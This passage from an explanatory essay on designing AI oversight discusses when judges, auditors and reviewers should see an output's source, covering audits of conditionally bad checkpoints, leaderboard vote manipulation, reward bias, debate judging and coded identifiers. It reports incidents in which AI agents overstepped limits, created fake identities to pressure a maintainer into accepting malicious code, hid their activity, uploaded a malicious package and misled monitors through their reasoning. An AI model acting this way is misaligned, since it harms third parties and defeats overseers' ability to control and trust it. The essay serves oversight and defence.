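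The records were also weak because they contained the system's own estimates of answer quality, not confirmed outcomes, so they wouldn't count as track records in the sense used here. Agents that often agreed on the same wrong answer could have earned good records for it.

MiniRep's gain of more than 7 points in mathematics is promising, but the check on the current answer may not explain all of it, because MiniRep also limits copies and leaves three of the ten agents out of each vote. The other results are mixed. Each dataset had only 100 tasks, so a gap of 2 points is about two tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests. The agents also answered separately, so the experiment doesn't show how corrupted agents might have influenced the others in a debate.

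The researchers separately report eight programming conditions in which corrupted agents built up a good reputation before misbehaving. MiniRep beat the best simpler method in five, tied in two and lost in one. It won by 1 to 3 points, or one to three tasks, so the results are weak evidence that it handles such agents better.

### What a good record doesn't show

Bayes' rule explains why a record is a poor defence against an agent that chooses when to misbehave. Suppose an operator gives a new checkpoint a 99% chance of being reliable and a 1% chance of being conditionally bad, meaning it works well on observed, low-stakes tasks but might sabotage an important one. The checkpoint then completes 3,000 low-stakes tasks without a failure.

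If the checkpoint's failure rate were the same on every task, this record would show that the rate was probably below 0.1%. But a conditionally bad checkpoint would have produced the same clean record. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the operator should still think there is a 1% chance that the checkpoint is conditionally bad. Another 30,000 clean results on similar tasks wouldn't change that.

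Even if a checkpoint has no hidden aim, its record on low-stakes tasks can be a poor guide to its work on high-stakes ones, because low-stakes tasks are often easier or different in kind. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task solves this problem, but it doesn't address a checkpoint that can tell when someone is checking its work.

To distinguish a reliable checkpoint from one that behaves badly only under certain conditions, the operator needs evidence that would probably differ between the two. It could audit a random sample of the checkpoint's real work after the work is finished, without signalling in advance which outputs it will audit. It could also use tests that the checkpoint can't easily tell apart from important work. If the checkpoint can easily tell them apart, passing the tests adds little evidence that it is reliable.

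Random audits also have to be frequent enough. Suppose an agent produces ten bad outputs and an audit always recognises a bad output. If the operator audits 20% of the agent's outputs, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If it cuts the share to 2% because the agent has a good record, the chance falls to about 18%. However good the record is, the operator still has to check any output that could cause serious damage before using it, because catching the problem afterwards would be too late.

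### How audits can confirm a bad reputation

A company has limited time for audits, so it's natural to spend more of it on sources with bad records. A source can then look bad just because the company checks it more often.

Suppose sources C and D both fail 5% of the time, but by chance the company's early audits found 8 failures from C and 2 from D. The company divides its next 1,000 audits in the same proportion, giving 800 to C and 200 to D. Auditors find 40 failures from C and 10 from D. The totals are now 48 and 12, so C still seems four times as bad, and the company will probably divide the next 1,000 audits the same way.

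Failure rates per audit reveal the mistake:

| | Source C | Source D |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 800 | 200 |
| Failures found | 40 | 10 |
| Failures per audit | 5% | 5% |

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that uses past crime data to decide where to send police. The paper represents two areas by red and black balls in an urn. Each day, the model draws a ball to decide which area an officer visits, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, the model adds another ball of that colour, which makes another visit to the same area more likely.

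If the areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of visits is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 8 red balls and 2 black ones, the red area's share averages 80% across runs, but it might settle at 65% or 90% in any one run. More data doesn't correct the error, because the model keeps collecting it in the wrong proportions.

A small real difference makes things worse. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every visit to the second area. It has correctly identified the area with more crime, but the data it collects greatly exaggerates the difference. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, the true rates justified sending 56.7% of visits to one of two areas, but the model ended up sending all of them there.

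The researchers correct for this by giving less weight to discoveries from areas that police visit more. If police go to an area 90% of the time, the model discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. In the Oakland simulation, this brought the shares close to the correct ones. It has the same effect as dividing each source's failures by its share of the audits, which gives 40/0.8 = 50 for C and 10/0.2 = 50 for D.

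Crimes that residents report don't depend on where police go, so including them reduces the distortion. But when Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the uncorrected model still settled on the wrong shares. A company might similarly learn of some defects from its users, but adding those reports to uncorrected audit counts won't necessarily fix the record.

### What failure rates per audit still miss

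As before, the rates also depend on which outputs the company audits. If it audited C's flagged outputs but a random sample of D's, and the judge were as accurate as the one in the earlier example, C's failure rate would appear to be 30% and D's 5%.

The auditors also have to apply the same standard to both sources. The remedy for the policing model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might fail if they don't. If auditors know that C has a bad reputation, they may count doubtful code as a failure that they would excuse from D. Dividing by the number of audits won't remove that bias, so the auditors should be blind to the source where possible.

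Every source also needs a minimum number of random audits, so the company can notice when a trusted source gets worse or a distrusted one improves. The chance of finding no failures from D is about 36% with 20 audits and 5% with 60. The company can spend the rest of its auditing time on the sources or outputs that worry it most.

Decisions about which outputs to use can hide information too. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the *selective labels problem*, which arises when the data for evaluating a new decision system comes from the system it would replace. For example, a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't observe whether that person would have committed another crime if released.

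An overseer that blocks everything from B has the same problem. If its record includes only failures that appear after it accepts an output, it will never learn whether B has improved, and it will keep blocking B because of the old 20% defect rate. D'Amour discusses statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating systems with this kind of missing data.

Unlike a court, a company overseeing AI can often find out what would have happened. It can run a random sample of B's blocked code in an isolated test environment and have engineers examine the results. Some defects appear only in real use, so the company could also accept a few of B's blocked changes at random, as long as it can easily undo them and a failure would do little harm.

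## Choosing an arrangement for each oversight task

An overseer that accepts a few of B's blocked changes at random is judging those changes and also learning how reliable B has become. These are different tasks, and a company may need to hide the source when the overseer judges an output but show it when the overseer judges the system that produced it.

### Ranking models by anonymous votes

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, describe the usual method, the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model a score and assumes that:

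probability that A beats B = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, A should win about 60% of their comparisons.

Voters shouldn't see the models' names, because the site uses their votes to measure how good each model is. A voter who takes a model's reputation into account mixes an old estimate of its quality into the new one. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but 10% of voters recognise A and always vote for it. A then wins 55% of the comparisons, which puts it about 35 points ahead on the usual Elo scale, a rating scale from chess. Collecting more votes doesn't remove this error.

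Deleting the names isn't enough, because a voter can ask a model who it is. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. The researchers asked models to identify themselves, partly to keep their own votes from affecting the ranking. They identified 64 private models from 10 providers but couldn't identify another 14.

A dishonest voter can get around the filter by learning to recognise a model's writing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attacker who queries models directly and uses their answers to build a classifier that recognises one target model. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, tested several such classifiers on prompts from Arena users. Each test paired the target's answer with another model's, so guessing would be right half the time. Their best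 classifier picked out GPT-4o's answer 91% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's 95% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100%. An LLM judge shown a few examples scored 82%, 90% and 96% for the same three models. On a second set of prompts, the judge's accuracy fell to between 62% and 68%, but the classifier's stayed at about 89% or higher.

These figures show what software can do. They don't show how often ordinary voters recognise a model, or whether those who do vote differently.

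Fleisig and colleagues simulated dishonest voting using about 100,000 real votes for 55 models. Up to 10,000 dishonest votes could raise a model by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 were often enough to raise one by two or three. Many of these votes didn't involve the favoured model, because changing its rivals' scores can also improve its rank. They didn't try this on the live site. Its main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so an attacker would probably need many more dishonest ones.

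Anonymity doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. In another simulation, the model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place after the researchers added comparisons with Hungarian prompts, on which it did well. Someone could do this while voting honestly, without knowing which answer came from Reka.

The site's operators therefore need the model names they hide from voters. To catch a dishonest voter, they have to notice that one person's votes always help the same model. To catch skewed prompts, they have to compare each model's results across languages and topics. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight and stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting.

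Hiding model names doesn't stop LLM judges from favouring their own models, so a company that uses LLM judges to rank models should also leave out each judge's verdicts on its own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked answers to medical questions, including answers from their own models. With names hidden, they favoured their own models by 1.24 on the study's measure of rank bias. Showing the names for 200 of the questions reduced this by only about 0.09.

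### Rewarding outputs in training

Developers also use judgments of outputs to train models. An LLM judge or a *reward model* (a model trained to score outputs) gives each output a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose the reward is the estimated chance that an output is good. In the example with sources A and B, an overseer that doesn't know the source gives an unflagged output a 97% chance of being good and a flagged one a 50% chance, so a flag lowers the reward by 47 percentage points. If the reward accounts for A's 2% defect rate, a flag on A's work lowers it only from 99.5% to 86%, or about 14 points. The better A's record gets, the less training discourages its mistakes. Some training methods rescale the rewards for each prompt, which can cancel this effect, but then including the record achieves nothing.

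Using a model's track record can do more harm when training compares outputs from different models. Suppose a blind judge gives A's output a 30% chance of having a defect and B's output a 20% chance. Adjusting for each model's defect rate changes these to about 7% and 34%, so A's output now ranks above B's.

If the company had to use one of the two outputs, A's would probably be the better choice. But the label no longer reflects what the judge found in them. If this happens in thousands of comparisons, the model in training may learn to write like A even where B's answers were correct. The judge's random mistakes tend to average out over that many comparisons, but a preference for A always skews the labels in the same direction.

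Some researchers deliberately label training data by its source, though, and this can work well. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own. One experiment used a model that wrote an average of 5.9 sections per answer. Training it to imitate answers with fewer sections made it write fewer, but training it to prefer whichever of two such answers had more sections made it write more.

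This suggests a way to make training data without a judge. A developer can collect answers from a larger and a smaller model in the same family and label the larger model's answer as better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared such labels with known correct answers. Fewer than a quarter of all pairs could be ranked this way, because both answers were wrong in most pairs. Among the pairs that could be ranked, the labels were right for 84.5% to 89.1% on search tasks for AI agents, but for only about two-thirds on reasoning tasks.

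Rough labels can still be useful because training draws on the average difference over many pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that preference pairs from a weaker model improved reasoning about as much as pairs from DeepSeek-R1 whose correctness a program had verified. But the method doesn't always work. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, answers from a pair of models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters didn't improve a stronger student.

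Labeling a large dataset by source therefore seems reasonable if the developer checks a sample from each kind of task. Using the source to reward a single output is much harder to justify, because on the reasoning pairs above it would have rewarded the wrong answer about a third of the time.

A reward can also depend on which model wrote the answer even when the reward model isn't told. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a correlation between an answer's reward and how typical the answer was of a particular language model, even for some of the best reward models. These reward models may give higher rewards to familiar styles, but the correlation could also arise if some language models write better answers.

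To separate these explanations, a developer can compare the average reward each model gets for answers that independent checks have found correct. If B's correct answers get lower rewards than equally good ones from A, the reward depends on something other than correctness.

The people or models that assign rewards should not know which model produced an answer, but the engineers who manage the training data should. If a checkpoint turns out to have cheated on its tests, the engineers will need to find and remove every answer it contributed.

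### Judging a debate between AI systems

In AI debate, the judge often can't check the debaters' claims directly, so a record of their past false claims looks especially useful. Suppose 5% of debater X's checked claims have been false, compared with 30% of debater Y's. If they contradict each other and exactly one is right, the odds are about 8 to 1 that it is X, assuming their errors are independent.

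But debaters don't choose which answer to defend. If the organisers happened to assign Y the wrong answer more often, Y would probably have made more false claims without being less honest than X. A fairer record would separate each debater's rate of false claims when defending the right answer from its rate when defending the wrong one. It would also focus on clear misconduct, such as invented quotations.

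If the judge trusts debater X because of its record, X can use that trust to win with a false claim. And if the developer trains the debaters on the judge's verdicts, X will sometimes earn a reward for its reputation rather than its argument.

It seems better to hide a debater's record from the judge and use it to decide how many claims to check. In an ordinary debate, a fact-checker might check two quotations from each side. If either debater has a history of inventing quotations, the checker could check ten from each. The judge would learn which quotations were false, but not which debater had the bad record. The number should be the same for both sides so that extra checking doesn't make one debater look worse.

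Hiding names doesn't make the debaters equally persuasive, so the organisers should also run each debate again with the sides swapped. Suppose that over 100 questions, the judge picks the same answer both times on 70, sides with debater X both times on 24 and sides with debater Y both times on 6. On the other 30 questions, the judge's answer changed when the debaters swapped sides, so the organisers should treat those questions as undecided.

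X's lead of 24 to 6 suggests that X is more persuasive or that the judge recognises and favours it. A judge that was guessing would pick the same answer both times on about 50 questions and split the rest roughly evenly between X and Y. Judges may also favour whoever speaks first, so a full test needs both speaking orders for each assignment of sides. That makes four debates per question, which is expensive.

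There is little direct evidence on hiding identities in this kind of debate. The experiments by Choi and colleagues had no separate judge.

### Approving an agent's action or code

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given it a cybersecurity challenge and open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

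An attacker could fool a reviewer who trusts a change because of who appears to have written or endorsed it. The review system should therefore check a source's identity before using its record, and the reviewer should judge the code without relying on the source's identity or record.

An agent's account of its own work can mislead reviewers too. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. When Anthropic later tested its new monitors on this incident, those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed it, because the reasoning persuaded them that the exercise was a simulation. A reviewer should therefore examine what an agent did before reading its explanation.

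The source's record is more useful for deciding how much checking the work needs. Take the version of the A and B example in which a missed defect wastes 100 hours and blocking a good output wastes 3. The company could send every unflagged change to a second blind reviewer that is as accurate as the first and makes errors independently:

| | A's unflagged changes | B's unflagged changes |
|---|---|---|
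| Number of changes | 443 | 380 |
| Defective changes among them | 2 | 20 |
| Best policy without a second review | Release all | Block all |
| Hours lost under that policy | 200 | 1,080 |
| Hours lost with a second review | 172 | 508 |
| Time saved per change reviewed | 4 minutes | 1.5 hours |

If a second review takes half an hour, it is worth doing for B's changes but not for A's. B's developer also benefits, because the company can accept B's good work instead of blocking everything.

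The program that assigns reviews needs the source's identity, but neither reviewer does. Ideally, the second reviewer shouldn't be told that it is second, because it could then infer that the change came from a source with a bad record. Reviewers that need the agent's log, which may reveal the source, can give two verdicts, as described earlier.

Cutting back on checks for A carries the risks described earlier, so the company should continue its random audits and still fully review anything dangerous. If the audits find more defects in A's lightly checked work than expected from A's record, the company has cut back too far.

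### Deciding whether to release a system

A release decision covers the whole system, so the people making it should see the system's full history, including failed tests, past incidents and the records of earlier versions.

The Claude incidents show why mild problems belong in that history. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It had already described milder forms of both in its system cards (public reports on how its models behave in tests). For example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login credentials.

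Anthropic's pre-release testing still didn't show how severe the problem was. The signs that mattered are easier to identify after an incident, and a long history will include many that never lead to anything. But a release panel that sees only the latest test scores cannot connect the signs.

The history should also distinguish between versions. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with features of the real incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A panel that treated "Mythos" as one system would have overestimated the newer version's rate. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

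Even a careful company's records can be incomplete. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic had first described the other three as closer to operational failures, but further analysis convinced it that the models' behaviour was misaligned. The company should therefore keep the original transcripts as well as its conclusions, so that later panels can check them again.

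The main argument against showing a panel everything is that its members may excuse bad results from a system they helped to build or have trusted before. To limit this, the company can mix the test transcripts with transcripts from earlier models and have graders score them without knowing which model produced each one. It should also set the passing score before anyone sees the results. The panel can then consider the scores together with the full history, and explain in writing any decision to release a system that didn't pass.

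One warning sign is a panel that dismisses a failure in one developer's model after counting the same failure against another's. Another is an incident after release that resembles something already in the history.

### Tracing failures and assigning responsibility

Suppose a company finds 12 failures in 4,000 outputs, with 1,000 outputs from each of four checkpoints. Nine of the failures came from one checkpoint, so its failure rate is 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for the other three together. The overall rate of 0.3% may seem acceptable if the company doesn't know about this difference.

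This is unlikely to be luck. If all four checkpoints fail equally often, each failure has a 1 in 4 chance of coming from any particular checkpoint. The chance that at least 9 of the 12 come from that checkpoint is:

220 × (1/4)⁹ × (3/4)³ + 66 × (1/4)¹⁰ × (3/4)² + 12 × (1/4)¹¹ × (3/4) + (1/4)¹² ≈ 0.0004

The numbers 220, 66 and 12 count the ways to choose which 9, 10 or 11 of the failures came from it. The company would have been just as suspicious if the split had been this uneven for any of the other three, so the chance of seeing such a split for one of the four is four times as large, or about 0.0016.

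The company should still look for other explanations before it concludes that the checkpoint caused the failures. One faulty instruction might have caused all nine, or the checkpoint might have received harder tasks. The calculation also assumes that the company didn't search through many possible patterns. If it had tried 20 unrelated ways of dividing the outputs into four equal groups, the chance of finding at least one split this uneven would be about 3%.

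#### Coded identifiers

The company can find this pattern only if it knows which checkpoint produced each output. The judge doesn't need that information, so the company can use coded identifiers:

1. When an agent produces an output, the system gives it a new random code.
2. A separate, restricted database links the code to the checkpoint, the running agent, its instructions and tools, and the person or team that started it.
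3. The judge sees the output without any of these details, and the system stores the verdict under the code.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator looks up the code, and the database logs who looked and why.

The code should be random rather than an ordinary hash of the model's name. Such a hash is a string that a public formula computes from the name, so anyone could apply the formula to a list of known models and find the match.

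An overseer that knows the checkpoint may still not know which agent it is judging. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes unique identifiers from *partial identifiers*, which several agents can share. For example, two agents running the same release share a version tag and a hash of their model weights. An overseer can use a partial identifier to find that a checkpoint fails too often, but it needs a unique identifier to stop the one agent that is deleting files.

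Several proposals would extend identifiers beyond a single company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an ID for each running instance, with further information attached. Such an ID differs from a watermark, which indicates only that a text or image came from AI, and from a system card, which describes a model but doesn't identify any one instance of it.

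*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing access tokens and API keys can help trace an agent that uses online services, but an IP address may not identify a particular agent. It also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users, which is another reason to restrict who can look up the codes. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to judge whether such schemes would work at scale.

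#### From the agent to the people responsible

AISI could trace what happened in July because it knew which model was running in each test. It ran its challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

The counts are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they first appear, because those 78 runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours. A split at least this uneven would have only about a 2% chance if both models were equally likely to misbehave, but that figure assumes independent runs.

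This sharing also shows why an account name is a poor identifier. One agent created several identities, and later agents reused accounts it had set up. Someone who saw only the public accounts might have mistaken one agent for several people, or several agents for one.

Tracing an action to a model doesn't settle who is responsible for it. AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Its monitoring couldn't block actions as they happened, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Holding only Mythos 5 responsible would leave those problems in place for the next model.

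The four Claude incidents show that grouping failures only by model can hide a common cause. They involved four different models, including an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so no single model stands out. But the same outside partner built all four exercises, and in each one a misconfiguration left internet access open. The database should therefore record who built and configured each task as well as which agent carried it out.

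A company can test its tracing before a real incident, for example by asking investigators to find the checkpoint, the instructions and the responsible team for 20 old outputs picked at random. Missing entries, or codes that lead to more than one agent, would show that the system isn't ready.

### The six tasks compared

| Task | Who sees the source, and when | Main argument against | Signs of failure |
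|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models on quality | Voters don't see it before voting; operators always can | Voters may recognise models anyway | One person's votes always help the same model; ranks depend heavily on the mix of prompts |
| Producing labels or rewards | Whoever assigns the reward doesn't see it; data engineers can | Labelling by source is cheap and sometimes works | Equally correct outputs get different rewards depending on their source |
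| Judging a debate | The judge doesn't see it; organisers use the record to decide how many claims to check | The judge can't verify every claim | The judge picks the same debater after the sides swap |
| Approving an action or code | Reviewers don't see it; a program uses the record to assign extra checks | Reviewers may need a log that reveals it | Random audits find more defects than the record predicts |
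| Deciding on release | Graders don't see it; the panel then sees the whole history | The panel may excuse a system it already trusts | The panel treats the same failure differently in different models |
| Tracing failures | Investigators see it when they look up a code | Attackers could use the identifiers | Codes are missing or lead to several agents |

For a task that isn't in the table, these questions should settle most of the design:

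1. Is the decision about one output or about the whole system? If it is about the system, the people deciding should see its history.
2. Will the verdict become a reward, a vote in a ranking or part of the source's record? If so, the judge should be blind, because otherwise the source's reputation will affect the data that people later use to assess or train it.
3. Can the judge check what matters by inspecting the output? If it can, the source adds little. If it can't, the company should first look for a way to check the missing facts and give the judge only the result.
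4. Would an accurate record change what happens to the output? If it would, a separate step can apply the record after the blind verdict or use it to order more checks. If it wouldn't, that step isn't worth building.
5. Could someone need to trace the output later? If so, the system should store a coded identifier from the start, because it may be impossible to work out the source afterwards.
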